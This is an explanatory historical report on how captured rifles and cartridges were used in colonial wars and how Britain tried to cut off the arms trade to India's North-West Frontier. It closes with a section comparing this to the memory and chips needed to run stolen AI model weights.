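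In some battles, powder was clearly not the limiting factor. The missionary Septimus Pruen described one that lasted 48 hours without casualties, because the two sides fired flintlocks at each other from out of range. People who were desperately short of powder would hardly have kept this up for two days. Pawełczak suspects that each side only wanted to scare the other off.

Command also mattered, especially in attack. During the Maji Maji rebellion of 1905–07, the rebels had some muskets and a strategy, but they came from societies without central rulers and chose leaders by lineage and clan, so nobody could coordinate the whole force. More powder would have helped individual groups but would not have solved that problem.

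A shortage of powder best explains why the Chagga had mixed armies and why the Kilindi valued captured stocks. It also helps to explain the decline of the Yeke. It explains defeats by European troops much less convincingly. In the revolt of 1888–90, Bwana Heri's men were armed mainly with breech-loaders, and they had a small cannon and an earth-backed palisade that German shells could not pierce. They started shooting at about 800 metres, too far to do any harm, while the Germans held their fire until they were within 300 metres. About 106 defenders and nine attackers died. At Kibosho, Chagga soldiers with Martini-Henry rifles kept firing through a day and a night, and the Germans, who had artillery and a machine gun, took the fort the next morning.

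## What happened to guns captured in battle once their ammunition ran low?

Four wars between 1879 and 1926 show how long forces could keep using captured rifles when they could not make enough cartridges. The Zulu took rifles and a large stock of cartridges from the British in one afternoon. Twenty years later, Boer guerrillas kept raiding British supplies. Filipino forces fought the United States largely with Spanish rifles and refilled cartridges. The people of the Rif mountains in northern Morocco captured most of a Spanish army's weapons and then looked for more abroad.

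### The Zulu after Isandlwana

On 22 January 1879 a Zulu army overran a British camp at Isandlwana. EBSCO, a reference publisher, says the Zulus captured almost 1,000 Martini-Henry rifles and hundreds of thousands of rounds. Popular histories often give 400,000 rounds, or about 400 for each rifle. Even 200 rounds per rifle would have lasted four battles at 50 rounds a battle.

People have long argued about whether the British lost at Isandlwana because they ran out of ammunition. According to EBSCO, soldiers were slow to hand out cartridges from heavy boxes that had to be opened with screwdrivers, and nearly all the dead had none left. The Heritage Portal's *British Ammunition Expenditure / Kill Ratio at the Battles of Isandlwana* disputes this, quoting a survivor who described breaking the boxes open and sending packets to the firing line. By one estimate, each soldier had 70 rounds on him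 and another 200 in the wagons. The size of the Zulu haul suggests the camp as a whole still had plenty, although men cut off from the wagons may well have run out.

The Zulu would have found it hard to use the captured rifles and cartridges well. A thousand rifles in an army of 20,000 is one for every twenty men. Warriors seem to have kept what they took, so one man might have had a rifle and few cartridges while another had cartridges that did not fit his musket. Some musket owners reportedly broke open captured cartridges to use the powder in their own guns, which used up rounds that nobody could replace.

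The South African Military History Society reports that Zulus attacking the British post at Rorke's Drift fired Martini-Henry rifles captured at Isandlwana earlier that day. This is doubtful, because most of the attackers came from the Zulu reserve, which had gone around Isandlwana and had little chance to loot the British camp there.

The Zulus certainly used the rifles at Khambula on 29 March, when more than 20,000 of them attacked a fortified British camp. Men with captured Martini-Henrys fired from behind the camp's rubbish heaps and helped to drive back British troops who had come out to counterattack. But many of their shots went high, which British accounts blame on sights set for too long a range. A few practice sessions might have corrected the mistake, but they would have used up cartridges. The attack failed, with around 3,000 Zulu casualties according to the National Army Museum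 and about 30 British deaths.

Nobody was selling Martini-Henry cartridges to the Zulu, so they could get more only by beating the British again. They did so on a smaller scale in March, when they overran a supply convoy carrying ammunition at Intombe. They still had enough ammunition to fire on the British at Ulundi on 4 July, less than six months after Isandlwana, but they lost the war there. The captured rifles would probably have become useless in time, but the war ended too soon to test this.

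### The Boers and British cartridges

When the Transvaal and the Orange Free State went to war with Britain in October 1899, they already had tens of thousands of Mauser magazine rifles, so they did not need captured guns at first. The National Army Museum describes how Boers using smokeless powder shot at British infantry from long distances and withdrew before a set-piece battle could develop.

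The Boers had an awkward mixture of weapons. *The Guns of the Boer Commandos*, in *American Rifleman*, includes a photograph of one volunteer unit, the Irish Transvaal Brigade. Its men are holding several types of Mauser, Martini-Henrys and captured British magazine rifles, so the unit needed at least three kinds of cartridge. The Boer republics had no coast, and most of their ammunition came by rail from Delagoa Bay until British troops reached the border station in September 1900.

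The Mauser cartridges were running short by then. A telegram from London in the Auckland Star's *Boer Munitions* (1900) reported that Louis Botha, the Transvaal's commander, had ordered Mausers back to headquarters until he could get more ammunition, and that his men were using other rifles. This brief wartime report may have exaggerated the problem, but other evidence also suggests a shortage. Welsh, writing for the Warfare History Network, describes a raid on the British base at Roodewal on 7 June 1900. Christiaan de Wet's men took all the .303 cartridges they could find, for the captured Lee-Metford and Lee-Enfield rifles they were beginning to use.

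McMullen (2012), in *Weapons of the Second Boer War*, counts the shared .303 calibre of most of the empire's rifles as a British advantage. Soldiers could use .303 cartridges from any column. But this helped the Boers too once they had the rifles, because every convoy they captured was likely to carry the right ammunition. In India, officials could at least ban .303 sporting rifles, but in South Africa the army brought both the rifle and its ammunition within reach of the enemy. It could not keep .303 cartridges out of the field without depriving its own troops of them.

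Commandos also searched abandoned British camps for dropped cartridges, but a successful raid could bring in far more. In February 1902 Koos de la Rey's men attacked a convoy at Ysterspruit, in the western Transvaal, after its leading wagons got stuck in a muddy river crossing. According to Battle Tours ZA, a South African tour company, De la Rey captured 170 horses, several hundred rifles and half a million rounds, which let him resume operations in the region. Half a million rounds would have given 2,000 men 250 each.

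Capturing cartridges from British convoys was dangerous. The Boers had 51 casualties at Ysterspruit, and they could not have chosen when a badly guarded convoy would pass. They also had to carry their booty away before reinforcements arrived. Late in the war the British built long lines of small forts, joined by barbed wire, which made it harder for commandos to move and attack convoys. So the British could reduce the flow of cartridges by guarding them better, but they could not stop it.

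### Refilled cartridges in the Philippines

The Filipinos who fought the United States from February 1899 had got most of their rifles during their revolution against Spain, taking some from Spanish garrisons and arsenals and buying others abroad. When the new war began, they controlled every seaport except Manila, so they could import arms freely. An American investigation estimated that they had about 40,000 guns. *Philippine–American War*, an encyclopedia article, estimates that 80,000 to 100,000 Filipinos fought in the regular and irregular forces, so at most about half had a gun. Many of the rest carried bolos, which are long, heavy knives.

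The number of cartridges the Filipinos had is much less certain. Their supply was already fragile because their main rifles were Spanish Mausers and Remingtons, and Spain had just lost the islands. The US Navy then blockaded the coast. A typhoon also cut off some supplies in July 1899, when it sank a ship carrying Japanese rifles and ammunition for the Filipinos.

Raids could not solve the problem for the Filipinos as they did for the Boers, because American troops carried Springfields and Krag-Jørgensens, whose cartridges did not fit the Spanish rifles. Filipinos needed American rifles to fire captured American ammunition.

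Filipino workshops therefore refilled old cases with black powder and often had to improvise primers from match heads, as Spanish insurgents and Māori had done with percussion caps. Some cartridges misfired, others were very weak, and the black powder smoke showed where the shooter was. Fighters had few good cartridges to practise with, and American soldiers often reported that Filipino fire passed over their heads.

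About ten to twenty Filipino fighters were killed for each American killed in combat. The same encyclopedia article gives American losses as 1,020 killed in combat and 2,930 wounded. For Filipino fighters killed, it cites an estimate of 10,000 from their president, Emilio Aguinaldo, and American estimates of 16,000 to 20,000. The National Museum of Health and Medicine reports that only a tenth of the American soldiers in hospital had been wounded by Filipinos. Surgeons spent much of their time on hernias and appendicitis.

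Bad ammunition must explain some of this, but the figures cannot show how much. The Americans also had artillery, warships and better-trained troops. The Filipinos turned to guerrilla warfare, in which small groups often fired a few shots and left, so in many fights they would have inflicted few casualties even with good cartridges.

Filipino fighters could still win at close range. On 28 September 1901, townspeople and guerrillas at Balangiga, on the island of Samar, surprised an American company at breakfast and killed most of it, mainly with bolos. They reportedly took about 100 rifles and 25,000 rounds, or 250 rounds a rifle. The ammunition fitted the guns and was a good supply for a small band, but it added very little to Filipino forces as a whole. The American army answered with a brutal campaign across the island, and resistance there collapsed within seven months.

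Ramsey's *Savage Wars of Peace* examines how the US Army pacified two districts with what its leaders called attraction and coercion. Attraction included schools, local self-government and lenient terms for men who surrendered. Coercion included burning crops and moving villagers into guarded zones, which cut guerrillas off from arms, recruits, information and the food they would have needed even with plenty of good cartridges.

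### The Rif after Annual

The Rif captures were on a different scale. Spain had been trying to occupy its zone of northern Morocco since before the First World War. In 1921 several Rif tribes united against Spain under Abd-el-Krim, a former official in the Spanish administration. Around the start of June they took a Spanish post at Abarrán. They killed 179 soldiers and captured four mountain guns, 250 rifles and an ammunition store, according to Guerrero's *Abd-el-Krim y la resistencia rifeña frente al Ejército español (1921-1927)* (2025).

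In July the main Spanish force collapsed at Annual, and the posts behind it fell one after another. Guerrero cites a calculation of 7,915 Spanish dead, while others put the number nearer 10,000. In his memoirs, Abd-el-Krim claims that his forces captured 20,000 rifles, 200 artillery pieces and almost two million cartridges. A later book quoted by Yabiladi, a Moroccan news site, gives the same number of rifles but only 129 artillery pieces and one million cartridges, as well as 400 machine guns.

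The figure of 20,000 rifles looks high. The whole Melilla command, to which the defeated army belonged, had 24,776 soldiers that month, and 4,637 of them were on leave. So 20,000 rifles would be about one for every man present, including those who escaped. Depots may have held spare rifles, but 20,000 is probably close to the maximum.

If the cartridge figures are roughly right, the Rif fighters had only 50 to 100 rounds for each rifle, enough for one or two battles. Machine guns made the shortage worse, since 400 of them firing continuously at 450 rounds a minute, a normal rate for the time, would have used up a million cartridges in less than six minutes. Abd-el-Krim's government also struggled to collect the cartridges that individual fighters had taken home, so it controlled only part of the total.

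Yet the war lasted almost five more years, partly because of good maintenance. The first commander of Abd-el-Krim's regular army, Chaib ben Hammu el Falah, was an expert at repairing Spanish guns. When he was called away from a repair, he hid part of the trigger so that nobody could sell the gun back to the Spanish. This reportedly impressed Abd-el-Krim so much that he gave him the command. A workshop at Annual employed 25 men, and local technicians opened unexploded Spanish aircraft bombs to make small bombs. One 200-kilogram bomb could supply enough explosive for 470 small ones.

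The army also tried to keep track of its ammunition. Its rules of August 1925 required every officer to know how many guns and cartridges his men had. A soldier who sold his gun went to prison until he had repaid its value. Most of Abd-el-Krim's fighters were tribesmen who served for limited periods. The regular army was small, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 men, although he claimed 6,000 or 7,000. But many regulars had learned to use modern weapons in the French or Spanish army, and a German deserter from the French Foreign Legion taught men to use machine guns and artillery.

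None of this could produce rifle cartridges in bulk. Paniagua López (2016), in *La intuición del análisis de redes de los militares españoles*, identifies battlefields and smuggling as the sources of arms. Spain paid about four million pesetas to ransom its prisoners, and Abd-el-Krim spent some of it on weapons. Boats brought arms and ammunition from Tangier, an international port on the edge of the Spanish zone. *Geschäfte und Politik*, a chapter of a German study of the war, describes foreigners who represented Abd-el-Krim in Europe and wanted mining rights in the Rif. Some of them also supplied goods or smuggled guns. The world war had left plenty of surplus weapons for them to buy.

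According to Pennell's *A Critical Investigation of the Opposition of the Rifi Confederation* (1979), the Rif state defeated another Spanish army in 1924 and repeatedly defeated the French in 1925. Those victories brought in more equipment, including French field telephones.

The attack on the French zone also made France an enemy. In June and July 1925 the two governments agreed to close their land frontier and patrol the coast together. They extended the limit for searching ships from three miles offshore to six, although the United States refused to recognise the change. A Spanish colonel, Luis Orgaz, had already proposed a system of passes for anyone moving goods between towns, markets and friendly villages. Each pass fixed the route and the quantity, and officials at the destination checked that all the goods had arrived. From August, other rules limited what people in friendly villages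 could buy for their own use, such as 20 kilograms of wheat or five litres of oil.

It is unclear how much ammunition these measures stopped. Paniagua López finds that the pass system failed to stop contraband and that arms smuggling continued until Abd-el-Krim's surrender in May 1926. But *Giftgas, Pocken und Typhus*, from the same German study, concludes that the closed borders had practically cut off resupply by the summer of 1925. Both claims can be true if smugglers still got through but brought much less than before. By then the Rif army was also fighting on two fronts and needed more cartridges, so even an unchanged supply would have been too small.

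People in the Rif had many reasons to give up besides a lack of cartridges. The blockade coincided with a much heavier attack. Spanish troops landed at Alhucemas, near Abd-el-Krim's capital, in September 1925. French squadrons flew 11,586 missions between May 1925 and May 1926 and dropped more than 1,400 tonnes of bombs. During the war Spain dropped around 10,000 gas bombs, mainly on civilian targets, and the blockade contributed to famine.

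### First hauls and later supplies

The table compares the largest haul with usable figures from each war. The Boer and Philippine rows cover single raids rather than everything the guerrillas captured.

| Haul | Rifles | Cartridges | Rounds per rifle | Further supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | Almost 1,000 | Hundreds of thousands | Roughly 200–400 | Occasional captures |
| Ysterspruit, 1902 | Several hundred | 500,000 | 1,000 or more | Raids on British columns |
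| Balangiga, 1901 | About 100 | About 25,000 | 250 | Little that fitted |
| Annual, 1921 | Up to 20,000 | 1–2 million | 50–100 | Smuggling and more captures |

The Rif fighters started with the fewest rounds per rifle but used their captured guns for the longest time. The Zulu started with several times as many rounds per rifle but won no comparable victory with their captured guns. Access to new ammunition therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount first captured, although four wars are too few to establish a rule.

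Controlling ammunition worked best in the Philippines, where the Filipinos had lost their source of Spanish cartridges, the navy restricted imports, and their opponents' ammunition was the wrong type for their rifles. Even there, the shortage made rifles less effective but not useless. A refilled cartridge could still kill at short range, and a man with ten good rounds could save them for an ambush.

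Ammunition control worked worst against the Boers, who could use the British army's standard cartridge once they had its standard rifle. Giving each British regiment a different calibre would have made stolen ammunition less useful, but it would also have made supplying the army very difficult. In the Rif, control failed while smugglers could get through and Abd-el-Krim had money to pay them. It probably became more effective after France closed its side of the frontier, but that required two European powers to cooperate against a small territory.

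### Training, numbers and tactics

All the large hauls came from armies that had more and better ammunition than their opponents. The Zulu captured so many cartridges at Isandlwana because the British had failed to stop them despite having that ammunition. The Zulu surrounded the scattered British troops and killed more than 1,300 of them. The Heritage Portal's *Smoke and Mirrors* points out that the British had rifles, cannon and rockets, while most Zulus had to get within about 30 yards to do much damage. Two months before the battle, Lord Chelmsford, the British commander, had predicted that the Martini-Henry rifle would surprise the Zulu so much that they would not be formidable after their first effort.

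Numbers explain part of that victory, but more than 20,000 Zulus attacked about 2,000 men at Khambula and lost. The British had dug in and kept their troops close together. At Annual, the Rif fighters had a moderate advantage in numbers, with about 17,000 men against some 11,000 Spanish soldiers. The Spanish had spread their men across many small posts, some without water, and the retreat turned into a rout.

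The same kind of gun was much more dangerous in trained hands. Many Boers had hunted with rifles since childhood, so they could use a captured Lee-Enfield well on the first day. The Zulu had to learn how a new rifle's sights worked during a battle. More cartridges for practice would have narrowed that gap, but they would not have given the Zulu army the Boers' horses or knowledge of the country, which also mattered.

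Ammunition supply is a better explanation for how long people could keep using captured guns than for who won. When the Boers made peace in May 1902, around 20,000 were still fighting, and De la Rey had captured half a million rounds only three months earlier. They gave up because the British had burned their farms, put their families in camps where thousands died, and sent more troops than they could hope to defeat.

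## What happened when Britain tried to cut off guns to India's North-West Frontier?

Officials, spies and politicians often recorded the prices of rifles and cartridges on the north-western border of British India, so we can trace the effects of arms controls more closely there than in Africa. The Pashtun tribes of the border, whom the British called Pathans, lived in the mountains between the Indian lowlands and Afghanistan. From 1893 Britain claimed much of this land but did not govern it directly.

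The Indian Arms Act of 1878 required a licence to make, sell, import or carry arms in British India. Section 15 also required a licence to own arms in certain areas. Hansard records that on 6 May 1899 the Punjab government extended this section to the border districts of Hazara, Peshawar and Kohat. Later rules in *The Indian Arms Act Manual* restricted imports of rifle parts, counted gun sights as parts, and banned imports of arms by post.

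But the Act applied only in the districts that Britain governed. A tribesman in the hills could keep any gun he could get, so the government had to stop guns and ammunition before they reached him.

### Where the modern rifles came from

In the 1880s the tribes' usual gun was the jezail, a long muzzle-loader made by local smiths. *Arms and Afghans in Makrān* (1986) reports that a few European breech-loaders had begun to appear by the mid-1890s. In 1897 and 1898 tribes rose against the British along much of the frontier and shot accurately at long range. The government's forces had 287 killed and 853 wounded in the two main campaigns, according to The Friday Times, a Pakistani newspaper. According to Hansard, the government acknowledged in 1899 that its enemies in Tirah, the highlands of the Afridi tribe, had rifles and ammunition similar to those of British troops.

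An inquiry estimated that the tribes had about 48,000 firearms, of which 7,700, or one in six, were modern arms of precision. According to The Friday Times's summary of the findings, local gunsmiths had built about 3,000 of the modern guns from illicit parts. The British had given another 2,500 to allies and border villages, and the army had lost 1,400 to thieves or in battle. That leaves 800 unexplained. If these figures are right, about nine in ten of the tribes' modern guns came from British India, either as complete guns or as parts.

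The parts came from the army's scrap. Between 1893 and 1898 Indian arsenals broke up 84,900 old rifles and sold the remains to merchants, who smuggled the useful pieces to workshops in the Kohat Pass. The Adam Khel, a branch of the Afridis, ran these workshops and employed armourers who had served in Indian regiments. The 3,000 rebuilt guns were equivalent to less than 4 per cent of the scrapped rifles, so a small leak was enough to supply many of the tribes' best weapons.

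### Stolen and refilled cartridges

The army was also losing an estimated three million rounds a year, mostly on the way from its depots to the frontier. That would be about 390 rounds a year for each of 7,700 modern guns, enough for nearly eight battles at 50 rounds a battle. The real supply was probably smaller, because the estimate is rough and some rounds must have gone elsewhere. But the army's supply line was clearly an important source of ammunition for the people it was fighting.

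Tribesmen also refilled cartridges. They dug lead out of the banks behind rifle ranges and searched battlefields for the empty cases that British and Indian troops had left during their campaigns, an estimated two and a half million. Smugglers imported relatively little ammunition for each rifle because, according to a 1912 official diary cited in *Arms and Afghans in Makrān*, owners often refilled a case seven or eight times. With seven refills, 200 cartridges could provide 1,600 shots, but only if the owner recovered every case and could find a new primer each time.

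The government responded with many small measures. During operations, soldiers picked up their own empty cartridge cases. Arsenals crushed scrap rifles with steel hammers, railway police searched luggage, and recruiters checked Pashtuns from beyond the border more carefully. Some sentries carried inferior rifles, so that thieves would have less reason to attack them.

These measures raised the price of arms and ammunition on the frontier. The Friday Times says this led the workshops to make complete rifles instead of buying expensive army parts. It dates this change to 1897, before most of the measures could have had much effect, so the date or the explanation may be wrong.

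The British left the workshops open because they preferred the tribes to have poor, locally made guns rather than good ones from army stores. Small Wars Journal describes the copies as nearly identical to factory rifles until the rifling began to wear out after about 300 rounds. At 50 rounds a battle, that is about six battles. The bolt was especially hard to make, so stolen army bolts remained valuable.

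### British and French dealers at Muscat

Better rifles soon began to arrive by sea. Muscat, the capital of Oman, lay outside the zone of the Brussels Act, and dealers there could import arms legally. Lorimer's *Gazetteer of the Persian Gulf* (1915), a handbook for British officials, describes how the Act diverted part of the African arms trade to the Gulf.

British merchants dominated this trade at first. Persia had banned arms imports in 1881 but could not enforce the ban alone, so in the late 1890s Britain persuaded Persia and the Sultan of Muscat to let British warships search their vessels. The navy soon intercepted 8,000 rifles and 700,000 rounds belonging to a London firm, Fracis, Times and Company. The firm sued the government, lost and went bankrupt. By 1899 the value of arms arriving directly from Britain had fallen by 80 per cent, according to The Friday Times.

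Some of the firm's goods had already reached the frontier. In November 1898 a British officer in the Kurram valley bought one of its rifles from an Afghan trader. Lorimer was an official in Southern Waziristan in 1901, when raiders dropped a cartridge case with the firm's initials on it. He found he could buy 5,000 of its cartridges a week locally. In his *Gazetteer*, he writes that the frontier took a growing share of the trade once buyers nearer the Gulf had enough guns.

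French dealers took over much of the business the British had lost. The most important was Goguyer, who arrived in Muscat in 1899. An 1844 treaty guaranteed French merchants free trade there, and in 1862 Britain and France had promised to respect Oman's independence. France also let some Omani dhows fly its flag, which stopped British patrols from searching them. Within eight years the French had about half of Muscat's arms trade, and the British had 24 per cent.

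Britain therefore could not close the market without French consent. As Lorimer explains, it could only try to stop exports from Muscat to places that banned arms imports, which by the end of 1902 included India, Persia, Bahrain and Kuwait. Britain and France discussed trading territory but did not reach an agreement. The Indian government considered giving up some villages near Pondicherry, a French possession in India, and France suggested that Britain hand over the Gambia.

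Governments inside the British Empire also supplied the market by accident. In 1907 New Zealand sold more than 17,000 obsolete guns, mostly Sniders and Martini-Henrys, to a Manchester firm on the condition that it export them only to Britain. *New Zealand Arms to Afghanistan* describes how the officer in charge recorded the markings and serial numbers and sent the shipment details to the War Office in London. Four months later, the War Office asked why he had sent them. By May 1909 an Indian newspaper was reporting guns with New Zealand and Australian markings on the frontier. Like the export bonds of the 1850s, New Zealand's condition did not control what happened to the guns after the first voyage.

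### Across the Gulf to Afghanistan

Dhows carried the guns from Muscat to Makran, the desert coast of south-eastern Persia. Local Baluch chiefs arranged the landings and provided intelligence. British officials believed that Barkat Khan, one of the busiest of these chiefs, succeeded partly because he had married the daughter of the head of Persian customs at the Makran port of Jask.

Afghan traders, mostly from the Ghilzai tribe, waited inland with camels. As many as 800 armed men guarded a caravan, and scouts rode about four days ahead. Some guns were on sale in Kabul nine weeks after they landed. Traders then took guns from Kabul and other Afghan markets to the frontier.

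*Masqat Arms Traffic. 1908–1909* (Malleson, 1909), a pair of secret reports by an Indian Army intelligence officer, describes a caravan from the winter of 1907–08 with more than 1,500 camels carrying 30,000 rifles and 200 rounds for each rifle. Members of two tribes, interviewed separately, gave Malleson's agents much the same account. But he warned that totals for the trade were unreliable because merchants exaggerated. One merchant put that season's trade with the Persian coast at 200,000 rifles. The Evening Post's *Persian Gun Runners* (1909) put the number smuggled the previous year at 40,000, and an MP gave 23,000 for 1908. A few tens of thousands a year is therefore a reasonable guess.

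Buyers considered ammunition when choosing a gun. An intelligence report in the India Office Records' *Arms traffic* (1909) found very little demand for German Mausers and Austrian Mannlichers, even though these were more modern than the Martini-Henry. The report suggests this was because the guns were unfamiliar, spare parts were unavailable, and owners could not quickly replace the ammunition. Afghans preferred the Martini-Henry and the Martini-Metford, a single-shot carbine that fired the army's .303 cartridge. Demand for .303 magazine rifles would have been very large, but dealers could not get many.

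### The blockade

British officials tried cheaper methods first. In 1908 a British shipping line refused to take Afghans to Muscat, so the Afghans used a rival line or changed boats at another port. Managers of the British telegraph line along the Makran coast sent out camel patrols to look for gun-runners, and told local people the patrols were there to speed up repairs. Naval crews who caught a dhow often threw its guns overboard, until officials learned that dealers were paying divers to recover them. The navy gave other captured guns to the Sultan, and many ended up back on the market.

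The navy began a proper blockade in 1909. Cruisers watched the Omani coast and reported suspicious departing dhows by wireless to a station at Jask, which relayed the reports to small armed launches near the likely landing places. This partly solved the problem that the customs officer at Russell, New Zealand, had faced in 1857, when he had two men and one boat.

British forces also landed on both sides of the Gulf. In December 1910 HMS *Hyacinth* put men ashore at Dubai to look for smuggled arms. The National's *Time Frame* calls the operation disastrous. In April 1911 about 1,000 troops landed in Makran and marched inland to scatter a large group of Afghans who had come for their guns or their money. Separately, at Kunarak, British troops killed two innocent Baluch tribesmen they had mistaken for Afghan smugglers.

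By October 1911 the blockade had cost more than £327,000, or about 4.9 million rupees at 15 rupees to the pound. Many rifles sold at Muscat for 40 rupees with 100 rounds, so the same money would have bought over 120,000 of them. According to a speech in Hansard (1910), 85,870 rifles arrived at Muscat in 1908–09. Buying up the rifles would not have been a lasting solution, because dealers would have ordered more.

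The Admiralty and the Indian government argued over prize money for the guns the navy captured. The Indian government offered about 3 rupees a rifle, the scrap value. The Admiralty replied that if the guns were that bad, it did not see why anyone was making such an effort to stop them.

The blockade also made enemies. The Adam Khel had closed their workshops when cheap imports arrived and invested their savings in gun-running. Afghan and Afridi buyers had paid in advance, and when deliveries stopped, the Muscat dealers refused to refund them. In 1910 Adam Khel men raided the settled districts and demanded compensation from the British, who refused. Officials feared a general rising, but the Khyber Afridis, the most powerful branch of the tribe, hesitated to lead one.

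Muscat itself remained open to the arms trade until 1912. The Sultan depended on British protection against tribes in the Omani interior, but he also earned about £8,000 a year in duty on arms. Under British pressure, he ordered dealers to send all arms arriving after 1 September 1912 to a government warehouse. The official reason was that private stores were dangerous, but local merchants pointed out that the new warehouse was the ground floor of a house where a large family lived. The British government eventually bought the entire stock of the two French dealers, and later gave some of the weapons to friendly local rulers.

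### What rifles cost

The table shows the most useful prices. They come from different places and cover different models, so they do not form a single series.

| Date | Gun and place | Price in rupees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | European breech-loader, frontier | 300 | *Arms and Afghans in Makrān* |
| Early 1900s | Rifle from Muscat, frontier | Over 300 | Lorimer |
| 1906 | Martini, Tirah | 500 | The Friday Times |
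| 1908 | Martini, Tirah | 130 | The Friday Times |
| 1908–09 | Most rifles at Muscat, with 100 rounds | 36–65 | Malleson |
| By 1910 | Rifle, place not stated | Fell from about 195 to 120 | Hansard |
| 1911 | Martini-Metford, Khyber | Rose from 250 to 350 | *Arms and Afghans in Makrān* |

The steepest fall, from 500 rupees to 130, comes from a newspaper article that gives no source and makes some mistakes elsewhere, such as calling the Snider a muzzle-loader. The lower price is plausible. A trader who paid 40 rupees for a rifle at Muscat spent about 1 rupee on the sea crossing and 20 on the journey overland, or 61 in all. According to Malleson, traders in 1908–09 hoped for a net profit of 200 per cent, which would mean selling at about 183 rupees. At 130 they would still have more than doubled their money. The MP's price of £8, or 120 rupees, is close to the newspaper's lower figure. He did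 not say where it applied, but it can't have been Muscat, where rifles were far cheaper.

The price of 500 rupees in 1906 is less well supported. Lorimer's figure and the one from 1898 are both nearer 300, and the MP's starting price was only £13. The seller in Tirah may have had a genuine British army rifle, which would have cost more than a Belgian copy. A fall from 300 to 130 would still be large. Malleson confirms the fall, reporting that prices had dropped in Afghanistan and that this was partly why traders bought fewer rifles in 1908–09.

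The MP also said that the price of a cartridge had fallen from twopence to less than a farthing, which is less than an eighth of the earlier price. Twopence is close to what the Canadian government paid per round in 1914. A farthing would hardly have covered the cost of making a cartridge, so the lower price is believable only for old stock that dealers were desperate to sell.

Prices rose once the blockade began. Officials in the Khyber said that the price of a Martini-Metford rifle rose by 100 rupees in 1911 because the trade from the Gulf had almost stopped. In the Sarhad, a region of Persia on the smugglers' route, the price of ammunition doubled between 1910 and 1911. Dhow captains charged about 1 rupee a rifle for the crossing in 1908, but wanted 30 in January 1913. They also wanted a deposit equal to the full value of their boats, up from a third.

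### What the prices can show

A higher price suggests that new rifles had become harder to get, but it doesn't measure how many rifles people already had. A man who had bought one for 130 rupees in 1908 could still fire it in 1911. The price could also rise because people wanted more guns, for instance when they expected a war, even if just as many were arriving.

In this case there is good evidence that supply fell. Captains would not have charged thirty times as much for the same voyage unless they expected to lose more boats. The higher fare added less than 30 rupees to the cost of a rifle, so it explains only part of the price increase in the Khyber. Traders also had to cover the cost of lost cargoes, and could charge more because they had less competition.

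The price increase may understate the shortage. After the losses of 1910, many Afridis had no money left for guns, and sellers could not raise prices much if few people could pay. For the same reason, the workshops found few customers when they first reopened.

Gun theft is another sign of how hard it was to buy a rifle. The MP told the Commons in July 1910 that thefts from frontier posts had practically stopped in the previous two years, when smuggled rifles were cheap. Thefts from army depots in India increased sharply under the naval blockade. Thieves risked their lives, so they would have been more likely to steal a rifle when they couldn't buy one cheaply.

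### Success at sea, stocks in the hills

The blockade largely broke the trade through Muscat. Some historians would give more credit to the warehouse and the purchase of French stocks, since dhows could have resumed their trips as soon as the cruisers left. But the naval patrols probably helped the diplomats, because dealers may have been more willing to sell their stock once they could no longer deliver it.

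The Friday Times concludes that the blockade came too late, because the tribes had already collected many weapons and plenty of ammunition. *Arms and Afghans in Makrān* partly supports this. It cites a British intelligence estimate that more than a quarter of the tribesmen had a modern gun by 1907, and the trade was even larger in the next two years. The MP claimed in 1910 that the tribes had some 200,000 modern rifles. That is probably too high, since he counted only 73,000 arriving in 1908 and 1909, and the inquiry had found just 7,700 a decade earlier. Still, even half his total would be thirteen times the inquiry's figure.

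The tribes had also begun to store ammunition. Malleson reports that many Afghan and Adam Khel buyers in 1908–09 took 4,000 or 5,000 extra rounds each, and expected to buy a larger share of cartridges the next year. This would make sense if they had enough rifles and wanted to keep them firing. Some also planned to buy early and leave their purchases with Baluch chiefs before the season's patrols began.

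Frontier tribes fought often, but few men would have fired 200 rounds in a year, and refilling made their cartridges last longer. To make most of these guns useless, Britain would therefore have had to maintain the blockade for a long time and protect its army's own cartridges throughout.

According to Small Wars Journal, Waziristan had more than 2,000 breech-loaders in 1902, nearly 140,000 modern rifles in 1919 and over 232,000 about twenty years later. The last two numbers look too high for Waziristan alone and may cover the whole frontier. They also don't separate rifles that arrived before the blockade from those that arrived after it. But they leave little doubt that the blockade failed to reduce the tribes' arsenal for long. During the First World War, British and Turkish armies left so many weapons in Mesopotamia, now Iraq, that this new supply was far larger than the old trade through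 Muscat.

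## How much computing power does a stolen AI model need?

Someone who steals an AI model copies its weights, a very large file of the numbers that make up the trained model. The model produces nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips, whereas a captured rifle usually came with some cartridges, so its new owner could fire it at once.

Using that file means running inference, which is how a trained model produces output. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The chips process the whole prompt first, then generate the answer one token at a time, reading billions of weights from memory for each one. *InferenceX Articles*, a collection by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that processing the prompt mainly takes processing power, while generating the answer depends much more on memory.

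Ordinary storage is far too slow for running a large model. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) describes an attempt to run Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), while reading most of them from a solid-state drive. The machine had to read about 12 gigabytes for each token and produced 0.44 tokens a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer, or roughly 750 words, would take 38 minutes.

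### Memory for one copy

A simple rule gives the amount of fast memory a model needs:

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for each conversation

Leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that they are disclosing less than before. The following example is therefore only illustrative. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The H200, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server contains eight of them, or 1,128 gigabytes. One server could run the model, with 128 gigabytes left for the other data it needs while running.

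Some open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, are about this size or larger. The eight-bit version of one Chinese model with a trillion parameters takes up 1.09 terabytes, according to *Kimi K2.5*, a personal web page about the model. The page recommends eight H200s, which would be a tight fit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but takes up less space, because DeepSeek stores most of them at half a byte each. According to NVIDIA's setup guide, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, the August 2026 version is about 890 gigabytes and runs on one server of eight H200s, which takes 15 to 20 minutes to load it.

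DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters, about 3 per cent, for each token. This greatly reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

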